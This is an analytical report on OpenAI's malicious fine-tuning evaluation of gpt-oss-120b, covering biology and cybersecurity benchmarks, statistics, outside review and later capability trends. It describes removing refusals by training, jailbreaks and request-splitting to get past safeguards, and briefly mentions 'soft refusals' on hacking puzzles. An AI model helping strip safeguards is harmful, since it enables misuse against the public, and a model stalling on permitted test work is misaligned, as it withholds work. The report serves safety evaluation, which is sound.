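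OpenAI kept two other sets of challenges out of training. One was Cybench, a public benchmark, minus any challenges that overlapped with OpenAI's other sets. OpenAI used it to decide when to stop training, because a model that trains too long on the same few hundred problems can memorise them and get worse at new ones. It saved the other set, the professional-level challenges, for the final test.

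The extra training seemed to improve results on the professional challenges slightly, but the difference was within the margin of error. One reason is that the original gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity tests, so the anti-refusal training that had helped so much in biology had no refusals to remove. The training data was also a limited stand-in for real attacks, with many cryptography puzzles but no examples of zero-days, which are flaws that a software's makers don't yet know about.

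### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI did not train a version further for self-improvement. Wallace and colleagues considered the model far from High in that category, and thought more training would add little because the model had already been trained on software engineering and research problems. The cybersecurity run gives this argument some indirect support. Most of the model's failures there came from general weaknesses in carrying out long tasks, such as poor use of time and tools, and the extra training did not fix them. Research also depends heavily on managing time and tools over long tasks.

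The paper and the card describe OpenAI's self-improvement tests differently. According to the paper's appendix, OpenAI tested both the released model and the anti-refusal version on five benchmarks. The card reports three benchmarks and refers to "the gpt-oss models", which may mean those two versions rather than the two model sizes. If so, OpenAI checked whether removing refusals changed the result.

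OpenAI tested only gpt-oss-120b because it is the more capable of the two models, a reason given in the paper but not in the card. This is a sensible choice for a worst-case estimate. But gpt-oss-20b is cheaper to modify and runs on ordinary computers, so people with few resources are more likely to alter that version. The paper doesn't estimate how much they could achieve with it.

Wallace and colleagues also used a near-final checkpoint, a copy of the model saved shortly before training ended. They say only that its capabilities were similar to those of the released model. They probably used it because OpenAI needed the results before it could decide on the release, and outside reviewers needed time to comment on an early draft. The difference between the checkpoint and the released model can change a close ranking. On a biology test of tacit knowledge, the fine-tuned model scores one point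 higher than o3 in the paper, but o3 ranks first in the card. A one-point gap means little in either document, but the reversed ranking is a reason not to combine scores from the two.

### Publishing the method but not the weights

OpenAI's description of how it made a model more dangerous could help others do the same. Wallace and colleagues judged that the benefits of openness outweighed this risk because they shared only high-level details. For instance, they report that OpenAI rewarded compliance and trained the model with a browser, but they don't provide the private data or a recipe others could follow.

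This seems right, because researchers had already published many ways to disable refusals, and a determined attacker would learn little new from the paper. Other developers had more to gain from it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a later survey, describes research on safety tools for open-weight models as limited, and OpenAI said it hoped its method would guide other companies' releases. OpenAI's paper later appeared at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference.

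Wallace and colleagues kept the weights of the fine-tuned versions private, though they did not argue for this at length. Anyone who had the weights would not need to collect the data, pay for the computing or have the expertise. OpenAI gave a small group of outside experts an early draft and unpublished details of the data and methods, so that people outside the company could judge whether it had tried hard enough to make the model dangerous.

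## What the fine-tuned model could do in biology

After malicious fine-tuning, gpt-oss-120b beat OpenAI's human experts on written questions about biological threats, but it was still worse than experts at working out why a laboratory procedure had failed. OpenAI lists that weakness first in explaining why the model fell short of the High threshold, and adds that a model that can't read images is of limited use in a laboratory.

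### OpenAI's five tests

All five of OpenAI's biology tests consist of written questions. Most concern legitimate laboratory work, on the assumption that a model that can troubleshoot an ordinary experiment could also help with a dangerous one.

| Test | What the model has to do | Size | Human baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | Write detailed answers about the five stages of creating a biological threat | Not given | About 20% (experts) | Above |
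| Virology troubleshooting | Choose the right explanations for problems in virology experiments | 350 questions | 40% (average) | Above |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Say how to fix a published procedure that contains a serious mistake | 108 questions | 42% (median of 19 PhD scientists) and 54% | Below both |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Answer multiple-choice questions on things specialists rarely write down | Not given | 63% (80th percentile) and 80% (consensus) | Between the two |
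| TroubleshootingBench | Find the mistake in an unpublished procedure | 52 procedures, three questions each | 36.4% (80th percentile of 12 PhD experts) | Below |

In the model card, o3 has the top score on the last four of these tests. Wallace and colleagues, who used a slightly earlier copy of gpt-oss, scored the fine-tuned model one point above o3 on tacit knowledge and below it on the other OpenAI tests they ran. They used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent the most an attacker could get out of o3 by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts.

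The long-form test is the only one with questions that are openly about weapons. OpenAI used an older model, o1-preview, to grade the answers after checking its grading against a biosecurity expert's. The human baseline is low, perhaps because few specialists know all five stages well.

OpenAI's documents describe several versions of the virology test. The card's main text describes 350 questions with images, but gpt-oss can only read text, and according to the card's appendix, OpenAI ran a text-only version. For the paper, OpenAI used a newer edition, the Virology Capabilities Test, and kept only the 101 questions that need no images. The average expert score reported in the paper, 22%, comes from the full test, so the experts and gpt-oss did not answer the same set of questions.

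Even so, models do well on this test compared with people. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialties. o3 scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the experts. OpenAI still placed o3 below its High threshold, so a model can beat most specialists on a written test without reaching that threshold.

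### Why the debugging tests mattered most

Before the gpt-oss release, o3 had exceeded the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, as METR (2025) pointed out in its review of OpenAI's method. METR therefore thought that ProtocolQA could be especially important in deciding whether a model counted as High.

The test's 108 questions are a small sample to rely on so heavily. A score of 40% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, just from the choice of questions. The procedures are also published, so a model might have memorised the correct version or look it up. OpenAI blocked certain websites, ran a classifier over the browsing records to look for cheating, and had people review everything it flagged. These checks can't detect what a model memorised in training.

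OpenAI created TroubleshootingBench partly to deal with this problem, after outside reviewers commented on its plans. Scientists with doctorates wrote up procedures that they had carried out themselves and that could not be found online. If a procedure came from a publication, they had to change several steps substantially. For each procedure, they invented three mistakes and described how the experiment would fail as a result. They submitted more than 100 procedures, and OpenAI kept 52 after other experts checked them.

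Many of the mistakes involve physical technique, such as how to homogenise a tissue sample. This makes the test a better guide to practical help than ProtocolQA, but its results are even less precise. The experts answered one question for each procedure, and Wallace and colleagues compared the models with them on the same 52 questions. With so few questions, a score of 30% has a margin of error of about twelve percentage points. The threshold is also uncertain. It is the 80th percentile of twelve experts, which is roughly the third-best score, and a different twelve could easily have moved it by several points.

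No model reached the expert threshold on either debugging test. The two results together are stronger evidence than either alone, especially since the models couldn't have memorised the procedures in the second test.

### What counts as expert level

In the model card, OpenAI calls the 54% baseline for ProtocolQA the experts' "consensus". In the paper, Wallace and colleagues call the same figure the 80th percentile, meaning that about one expert in five did better. These are different measures, as the tacit knowledge test shows. A panel submitting its most common answer to each question on that test would get 80%, which is the consensus score, while an individual at the 80th percentile scored 63%.

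The paper's label is more likely to be right for ProtocolQA, because the test asks for short answers in the expert's own words, which makes a panel's most common answer harder to identify than in a multiple-choice test. The discrepancy doesn't affect the finding on gpt-oss, because every model scored below even the median expert. It could matter for a later model that scores 55%, which would beat either a whole panel or one good scientist, depending on which label is right.

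The choice of baseline matters more for tacit knowledge, where every model beat the 80th-percentile expert but none beat the expert consensus. A novice would use a model in place of one good adviser rather than a panel, so the 80th-percentile baseline of 63% seems more relevant to OpenAI's definition of High. By that measure, the models had already reached expert level, at least on multiple-choice questions.

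Wallace and colleagues also had several copies of the fine-tuned model answer each tacit knowledge question independently, then took the most popular answer. Adding more copies did not improve performance.

This suggests that the model's mistakes were consistent. Suppose a model had a 70% chance of getting each question right and its errors were random. If it answered each question five times, its most common answer would be right at least 84% of the time, which would beat the expert consensus. If the model instead always got the same 30% of the questions wrong, voting would leave its score at 70%. The real result looks much more like the second case, so an attacker probably couldn't correct these mistakes by paying for more attempts. But the test was multiple-choice, and voting is harder to apply to the open-ended advice an attacker would want.

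### Lost refusals and new abilities

The released gpt-oss-120b scored zero on the long-form questions because it refused every one, so the improvement after fine-tuning reflects greater willingness to answer as well as any change in ability. Willingness seems to explain most of it. According to OpenAI, the versions of gpt-oss without refusals all seemed able to put together relevant information for each of the five stages. The anti-refusal version had no special biology training, so it must have got that information from its original weights or through the browser.

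The other tests measure ability more clearly, because the released model rarely refused them. OpenAI checked that it never refused on ProtocolQA, so any gain by the fine-tuned model there must come from better debugging or better use of the browser. OpenAI had tried hardest to improve debugging, using training data made for it, but the fine-tuned model still scored below the median expert.

One possible reason is that the mistakes in that data came from o3, which itself scores below the median expert on ProtocolQA. Those mistakes may be easier to spot than the ones that ruin real experiments. An attacker with help from a few experienced biologists could write better examples, though probably far fewer.

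Wallace and colleagues did not try training the model on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out, and they acknowledge that an attacker might also raise the scores this way.

### How other open models scored

OpenAI ran its own biology tests on three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2. It began with DeepSeek's model and added the other two when they came out partway through the work. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the four, but its lead varied a lot:

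- **Long-form biorisk questions.** The differences between gpt-oss and all three rivals were within the margin of error.
- **Tacit knowledge.** Kimi K2 performed about as well as gpt-oss.
- **ProtocolQA.** gpt-oss was slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528.
- **TroubleshootingBench.** gpt-oss was clearly better than the rivals, and the difference was statistically significant even for the version without malicious fine-tuning.

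Wallace and colleagues tested the rival models without malicious fine-tuning or the same browsing tools, so the scores understate what an attacker could do with those models. On the long-form questions, the researchers combined jailbreaks with repeated sampling to get past refusals. They also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial search tool apparently built on DeepSeek R1, to estimate how much browsing would help an open model.

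OpenAI concluded that no open model consistently outperformed the others in biology, and that on most tests some existing model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. The results support this except on TroubleshootingBench, where gpt-oss led but all the models scored below the expert threshold. This exception deserves more attention than it gets in the summary, because TroubleshootingBench is the test closest to practical laboratory work and the one on which memorised material helps least.

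### SecureBio's tests

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on the risks of new biotechnology, provided a partly independent check. It also advised OpenAI on its fine-tuning method, but only its test results are relevant here. The paper reports results on four of its automated tests:

- **Human Pathogen Capabilities Test.** This covers essential knowledge for working with a set of pathogens that experts selected.
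- **Molecular Biology Capabilities Test.** Its 200 questions cover a broad range of basic laboratory methods.
- **Virology Capabilities Test.** Models answered the 101 questions without images.
- **World-class Biology.** These 70 open questions call for expertise that only a few people have, and graders score the answers against a rubric.

Averaged over the four tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. In the model card, however, OpenAI writes that the fine-tuned model generally scored above DeepSeek's model but "remained below our OpenAI o3 models in overall reliability and depth".

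The two accounts can both be true because the card's summary also covers long design questions, tasks for AI agents and manual red-teaming. A model could match o3 on short questions and still be less dependable over a long exchange with an expert. Neither document gives enough detail to show how large that difference was, and the card's wording is OpenAI's summary of SecureBio's findings.

The gap matters because OpenAI's case relies heavily on gpt-oss being weaker than o3. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned model remains below o3 on average, which matches OpenAI's internal tests. But the two models were about equal on SecureBio's automated tests, which are the outside evidence they report. These results suggest that a well-funded attacker could bring gpt-oss-120b close to o3 in biological knowledge, with the remaining gap mostly in reliability and debugging. Matching o3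 wouldn't by itself put gpt-oss over the High threshold, but gpt-oss would then be no further below the threshold than o3, which OpenAI already considered close to it.

OpenAI notes that the browsing software used for DeepSeek's model added some uncertainty to the comparison with gpt-oss, and a lead of 3 to 5 points could partly reflect a poor match between DeepSeek's model and its tools. SecureBio finished its analysis before Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, so OpenAI based its statement that these two had become "competitive" with the fine-tuned gpt-oss on its own follow-up comparisons.

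SecureBio's human baselines should also be interpreted with care. In a later report on another model, SecureBio explains that its experts often answer only some of the questions in a test. This is sensible, since few virologists know every branch of virology, but it means that a model's score on the whole test isn't directly comparable to a specialist's score on a selection. The same report shows how much refusals can distort results for closed models. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused 35% to 90% of the questions on pathogens and molecular biology, but scored higher than the model under review on those they answered.

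### What novices achieved in a real laboratory

OpenAI defines High by how much a model helps novices, but none of these tests includes novices. The debugging questions include a clear written account of the procedure and what went wrong. A novice may not know which details to mention, or may not notice that the experiment has failed. A novice who gets a correct answer still has to carry it out by hand.

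*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this step directly in a randomised trial. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of them first received four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet without language models. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, with goals but no instructions for reaching them.

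Participants in the trial used the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in the summer of 2025, with the safety classifiers switched off. OpenAI released gpt-oss during the trial, so these models were of the same generation as gpt-oss. The trial's comparison with internet users also resembles the 2021 baseline in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five with internet alone (6.6%). The models gave no visible advantage, but with only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real advantage. The results are compatible with a success rate for the language-model group anywhere from about a quarter of the internet-only rate to 2.6 times that rate.

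The groups differed more on smaller steps. In cell culture, which means keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. This difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, but met it among people who attended at least 35 sessions. People with models also finished the task about six days sooner. The researchers broke four tasks into a total of 22 stages, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

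Hong and colleagues combined the results in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the main outcome. They estimated that language models made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests a modest benefit, and a very large one looks unlikely.

The participants' experience helps explain why strong test scores didn't translate into more completed work. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but they often recommended the wrong materials on a task that required exact choices. People with models placed their first orders sooner than people without them but got the right materials at about the same rate. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, which makes sense for skills that are easier to copy from a video than from text.

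The trial is also somewhat relevant to OpenAI's point about images. About 60% of participants with access to models uploaded pictures for analysis, but those who uploaded more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. This suggests that a text-only model such as gpt-oss may lose less practical value than OpenAI implied, although an exploratory comparison within one task can't show that images are useless.

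The trial makes OpenAI's finding on gpt-oss more plausible. Models that beat experts on written tests gave beginners limited help with real work, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss was roughly comparable to o3 on such tests. But participants did not use a maliciously fine-tuned model like OpenAI's, which was trained to search the web for information on this subject. An attacker could also have more than eight weeks, work in a team or start with some training. The risk of severe harm depends more on a small number of unusually capable people than on the average student, and a trial of this size provides little evidence about such people.

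It also can't settle the question for newer models. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the group's own biologists assessed a later OpenAI model by hand and found that it gave experts meaningful help on tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, although they still had to make up for its limited judgement.

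## What the fine-tuned model could do in cybersecurity

Malicious fine-tuning substantially raised many of gpt-oss-120b's biology scores but barely changed its cybersecurity scores. The version OpenAI trained on hacking exercises did slightly better than the original on hard puzzles, but the difference was smaller than the margin of error. It never completed an attack on a small simulated network without help.

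### Puzzles and simulated networks

The first kind of test used capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model must find a hidden piece of text. An in-house expert sorted them by the skill they require. According to the model card, OpenAI required every collegiate and professional puzzle to involve at least two linked steps, and excluded any that a contestant could solve by copying a textbook example. The professional set matters most here because OpenAI kept it out of the 264 puzzles it used for fine-tuning.

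A cyber range is an emulated network. The model receives a goal and a login key, then must plan and carry out a series of steps in the right order. OpenAI had five such scenarios, four easy and one of medium difficulty. Wallace and colleagues describe them as longer and harder than the puzzles but simpler than a real company's systems. The ranges also come closer to testing what OpenAI defines as High capability, which includes automating whole attacks.

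OpenAI had no human scores for either test, but Wallace and colleagues expected a security professional to solve all five networks and most of the puzzles. They thought poor results would be a strong sign that a model lacked skills needed to reach High, though good results would not prove that it had reached that level. Reading poor results this way is reasonable as long as the testers tried hard enough to get good ones.

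### What pass@12 measures

OpenAI ran each model 16 times on each puzzle and reported a figure called pass@12, the estimated chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. If a model succeeds in c of n attempts, the standard estimate for k attempts is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, so the fraction is the share of groups of k attempts that contain no success. There are 1,820 ways to choose 12 attempts from 16. If only one attempt succeeded, 455 of those groups exclude it, and pass@12 is 1 − 455/1,820, or 0.75. If two succeeded, only 91 groups exclude both, and pass@12 is 0.95.

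| Successes in 16 attempts | Success rate per attempt | pass@12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 6.25% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 12.5% | 0.95 |
| 4 | 25% | 0.9995 |
| 16 | 100% | 1 |

Pass@12 can give nearly the same score to a model that solves puzzles reliably and one that solves them only occasionally. Suppose one model solves 20 out of 100 puzzles on every attempt, while another solves 21 of the 100 in just two out of 16 attempts each, and neither ever solves the rest. Both get a pass@12 of about 20%, but on a single attempt, the first would solve 20% of the puzzles and the second would solve 2.6% on average.

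Counting rare successes makes sense for a worst-case estimate, since an attacker working on a private copy of some software can fail many times without anyone noticing. But pass@12 is a poor way to detect what fine-tuning did. Reinforcement learning rewards successful attempts, so it could easily make a model more reliable on puzzles it already solves occasionally. A model that went from two successes in 16 attempts to 16 would raise its pass@12 score on that puzzle by only five points. The small gain on the professional puzzles could therefore hide a larger gain in reliability.

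The card doesn't name the estimator OpenAI used. For one success in 16 attempts, a cruder method that treats the observed success rate as the true one gives 1 − (15/16)^12, or 0.54 instead of 0.75. The choice matters little for comparisons within the card if OpenAI treated every model alike, but it matters for comparisons with scores from elsewhere.

Wallace and colleagues calculated the error margins by repeatedly drawing attempts at random from each puzzle's results, with repeats allowed. They labelled the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile a 95% confidence interval, although it covers only 90% of the draws. They warn that the method can produce skewed intervals. One reason may be that drawing with repeats reproduces the cruder estimate, so a puzzle with a single success counts as solved in only about 54% of draws. The method also doesn't account for chance in OpenAI's choice of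 puzzles. A proper 95% interval would be wider, which makes the small gain from fine-tuning even less certain.

### The scores

On the professional puzzles, the fine-tuned model scored three percentage points below o3. OpenAI did not report the fine-tuned model's score on the collegiate puzzles, where o3 came first and the ordinary gpt-oss-120b second. OpenAI tested the public version of o3, but it refused only 0.7% of the time, so refusals hardly affected its score.

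Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI judged both o3 and ChatGPT agent to be well below the High threshold in cybersecurity. A fine-tuned gpt-oss that roughly matched o3 would then also be well below it. Matching o3 is therefore less concerning in cybersecurity than in biology, where OpenAI had described its models as close to High.

Every model scored 0% on the simulated networks without hints. OpenAI ran 30 trials for each test. If that means 30 per scenario, a model could still have a true success rate of nearly 10% on any one scenario, which would give it about a 70% chance of at least one success in a dozen attempts. The combined results are stronger evidence. If the five scenarios were equally hard, 150 failures in a row would put the success rate below about 2%, and the chance of at least one success in a dozen attempts at roughly a fifth or less.

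The two documents give conflicting accounts of how the models did with help. OpenAI designed three versions of each scenario. In one, the model got only the goal and the key. In another, it also got a rough plan as hints, and in the third it got part of the code for a solution. In the card, OpenAI reports that no model solved any scenario "unaided or with hints". Wallace and colleagues write that all models scored 0% "unless they were given hints", which implies that at least one model sometimes succeeded with them.

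The difference may exist because Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final copy of gpt-oss. It may also come from rounding, because the card uses the single-attempt success rate for the version with hints. One success in 30 trials on one scenario would be a 3.3% success rate for that scenario, but less than 1% averaged over all five. OpenAI doesn't report results for the version with partial code.

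This matters because a person with some training could supply a rough plan. The result without hints is the right test of whether a model can run an attack alone, while the result with hints is better evidence of how much it adds to a moderately skilled attacker's abilities. The documents conflict on how much it adds.

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with Chinese open-weight models in biology, but only with o3 in cybersecurity. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of an open coding model from Meta, fills a little of this gap with results for four models on 40 puzzles from Cybench, the public benchmark that OpenAI used to decide when to stop fine-tuning. With ten attempts per puzzle, the unmodified gpt-oss-120b solved 11, Qwen3-Coder and Meta's model 10 each, and Llama 4 Maverick 7. The one-puzzle lead suggests that gpt-oss was about as good at these puzzles as other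 open models. It solved nine of the 14 easy puzzles but none of the eight hard ones, while each of the other models solved one hard puzzle.

### Why the extra training helped so little

Anti-refusal training and web browsing, which brought most of the improvement in biology, did little in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues report that the original gpt-oss never refused the tests. They also found that even after training with a browser, the fine-tuned model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing helped in only 4%. If the 4% refers to all cases, browsing helped in about 15% of those where the model tried it. These figures are approximate because a language model classified the cases. OpenAI had blocked sites with published solutions, which removed the easiest way for browsing to help, but a real attacker wouldn't have an existing solution to look up either.

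*Code World Model Preparedness Report* complicates the claim about refusals, because its testers saw several "soft refusals", in which gpt-oss-120b gave general advice on how to approach a puzzle but did not take the steps itself. They thought this might have contributed to its score of zero on the hard puzzles. OpenAI may have counted only outright refusals, or its instructions may have led the model to act more often. Soft refusals are also hard to distinguish from giving up. Any hidden reluctance probably didn't make a large difference in OpenAI's own tests, since OpenAI also tested an anti-refusal version and found that no version of gpt-oss beat o3.

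Most of the failures Wallace and colleagues saw had little to do with hacking. The model misunderstood time limits on its tools, waited on slow commands, abandoned promising approaches and guessed the answer when it should have kept working. It also made poor use of the hints in the network scenarios. The researchers weren't surprised that training on a few hundred security puzzles didn't fix these problems, given how much training the model had already had.

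This explanation is plausible. If the model mainly lacked patience and organisation, though, an attacker could try to make up for this with better software around the model, without any training. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they gave it only basic tools, and they cite earlier work in which models did better with software that tracked progress and handed parts of a task to other copies of the model. Such software keeps improving after a release, and anyone who has downloaded the weights can use it with them. The card also describes the puzzle scores as likely lower bounds for this reason.

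Wallace and colleagues also tried other methods, including having the model propose several possible next actions at every step and pick the best, and training it on another model's successful attempts. No method added more than four percentage points, and they concluded that none would bring gpt-oss up to o3's level. That conclusion is slightly odd, since four points would more than close the three-point gap in the card. Probably the gap was larger for the copy of the model in the paper, or the gains would not add to those from reinforcement learning.

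The remaining option was to let the model keep trying. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to its scores on the professional puzzles:

pass@k = 100 · (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and α reflects how much repeated attempts fail in the same way. If α is 1, the attempts are independent, and if it is 0.5, a hundred attempts are equivalent to ten independent ones. From this curve they estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to reach 75%.

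The estimate is rough, and they call the method naive. If they fitted the curve to 16 attempts per puzzle, as in the card, the estimate extends about 23 times beyond the data. The formula also assumes that the model would solve every puzzle given enough attempts. If it can't solve some of them at all, it might never reach 75%.

The need for 367 attempts is more reassuring about break-ins than about the search for new flaws. Wallace and colleagues think a well-funded attacker could make that many attempts on private machines when searching public source code for flaws, but that the number would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

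### Closed models since then

Wallace and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that the best models were well below expert attackers and struggled to carry out complex operations from start to finish. That is no longer true of the best closed models. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, task length would grow nearly sevenfold in 13 months. Two models released in spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded the trend.

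OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the level above High. A model reaches Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks. It also qualifies if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target.

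Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of developing attacks from known flaws. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did far better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and discovered two unknown flaws in the process. In separate expert-led tests, it found new flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working attacks on both. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company released the model two days after the announcement, with stronger protections against misuse. OpenAI planned to limit the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first, which it can't do with gpt-oss.

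An outside test found a similar pattern. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the institute's hardest simulated network, which has stronger security controls than its earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards switched off, both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Sixteen months earlier, gpt-oss and o3 had failed on all five of OpenAI's much simpler networks.

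### Open-weight models since then

Open-weight models have also improved quickly but still trail closed models. AISI first published an estimate of the gap in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI found that the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The estimate is based on 70 tasks testing specific skills and on a smaller number of simulated networks, which AISI considers weaker evidence.

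One of those networks, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers and requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, found that the newer Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so UK AISI and CAISI concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had initial access.

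A success rate of one in ten matters more when attempts are cheap. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on one of its networks would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 with the closed models it used as a reference.

The best current measurement comes from the research group Epoch AI, which combines cyber results into a single index. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model, scores where the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) listed the finding in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October. The finding doesn't show that the gap has widened since July, because Epoch and AISI measure the gap differently.

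GLM-5.3 can also do things that no model OpenAI tested in August 2025 could do. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that it can build complete working attacks on its own. They work at Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, but Epoch's research supports their finding. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

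If the gap stayed at six to seven months, an open-weight model would match GPT-6 Astra in about March or April 2027. That is a guess based on a short trend, and AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its own estimate whether open models would repeat the jumps closed models made in the spring.

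## What outside reviewers were asked and what became of their advice

OpenAI designed and ran nearly all the biology and cybersecurity tests itself. To find out whether it was trying hard enough to make the model dangerous, it asked three outside reviewers to criticise its method: METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a researcher who has studied how AI agents exploit software flaws. OpenAI says in the model card that it acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations. It only partly met one of METR's most important requests, to explain clearly what a model has to do to count as High.

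### What the reviewers received

The reviewers got an early draft of the paper by Wallace and colleagues, unpublished details of the training data, and information about the software that ran the models during tests. They also had a one-hour question session with the researchers. They first saw results for o4-mini, which OpenAI had already maliciously fine-tuned. METR stated in October 2025 that OpenAI also shared transcripts of o4-mini's tests. Transcripts can show whether a model failed because it lacked knowledge or because of something an attacker could easily fix.

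The reviewers gave their advice before OpenAI ran its experiments on gpt-oss-120b, so they had a chance to improve the experiments but could comment only on a plan. METR checked what OpenAI had done with its advice by reading the published paper, and by then anyone could download the weights.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains why the company asked outsiders to review how it had tested the model (a methodology review) rather than run their own tests. Few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise for malicious fine-tuning on this scale, so OpenAI thought outsiders would help more by checking its work than by trying to repeat it.

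That is a good reason not to ask METR to repeat the training, but it doesn't explain why so few outsiders tested the finished versions, since testing takes much less computing power. SecureBio did this in biology, and a security company could have done the same for the version trained on hacking.

GPT-5, which OpenAI also released in August 2025, got broader outside testing. OpenAI lists outside assessments of the model's autonomy, scheming, laboratory planning and offensive cybersecurity. It gave specialists a version of GPT-5 that didn't refuse requests and had them work through their own biological scenarios, then rate how much the model would help an expert and a novice. The gpt-oss card describes no such panel, although OpenAI can't withdraw gpt-oss as it can GPT-5.

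### What OpenAI left out of the review

OpenAI set three conditions for recommendations. They had to concern elicitation or additional tests, be relevant to catastrophic risk, and be feasible for OpenAI to carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. The time limit ruled out anything like the eight-week laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues ran with novices. An earlier version of the guidelines had also invited advice on mitigating the risk, but OpenAI later dropped this.

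METR did not evaluate whether OpenAI should release the weights, and OpenAI did not ask it to consider attackers with more resources than the simulated one. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own purposes and then publishes the result for others to develop further. The company might mean no harm, but its model could be more dangerous than anything OpenAI tested.

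METR's task on the High threshold was also narrow, since it could comment on whether OpenAI had explained its criteria clearly and gathered its evidence properly, but not on whether the criteria were right. In the card, OpenAI says it engaged the reviewers to "independently review and validate" its fine-tuning method. A reader could easily mistake this for outside approval of the release, which METR did not give.

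### METR's six urgent recommendations

METR made seven recommendations about elicitation and six about additional tests. It also suggested one mitigation and asked for three pieces of information. It marked six of these 17 items as high-urgency.

| What METR asked for | What OpenAI did | METR's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the ProtocolQA results are robust | Fixed a version that had overstated scores and reran all models | Implemented |
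| Train on biology data more like ProtocolQA | Added laboratory procedures into which o3 had inserted mistakes | Implemented |
| Show how biology and cybersecurity scores change with more computing during the test | Published plots for some tests | Implemented |
| State what computing, expertise and data a low-resource attacker would have | Described its simulated attacker | Implemented |
| Separate failures caused by refusal from lack of ability | Published separate results for the anti-refusal version | Implemented |
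| Give and justify clear criteria for High, and explain the use of ProtocolQA | Explained ProtocolQA but not the criteria | Partially addressed |

The correction to ProtocolQA favoured release because the faulty version had overstated models' debugging ability. Neither METR nor OpenAI says how much the scores fell. OpenAI also reran o3 with a list of blocked websites, so that o3 and gpt-oss faced the same restrictions.

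OpenAI describes the second item oddly. It says in the card's appendix that it tried training data similar to ProtocolQA "to confirm no harmful uplift", but a worst-case test is meant to produce as much uplift (added ability to do harm) as possible. This may be careless wording, since Wallace and colleagues say they built the data to improve the model's debugging. They don't report results for a version trained without this data, so it is unclear whether METR's suggestion made a difference.

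OpenAI did more on the third item than METR credits it for. METR mentions only the plot for voting on the tacit knowledge test, but the paper also has plots for the hacking puzzles, including one of how scores rise with repeated attempts. The only biology plot covers a multiple-choice test and leaves out both debugging tests.

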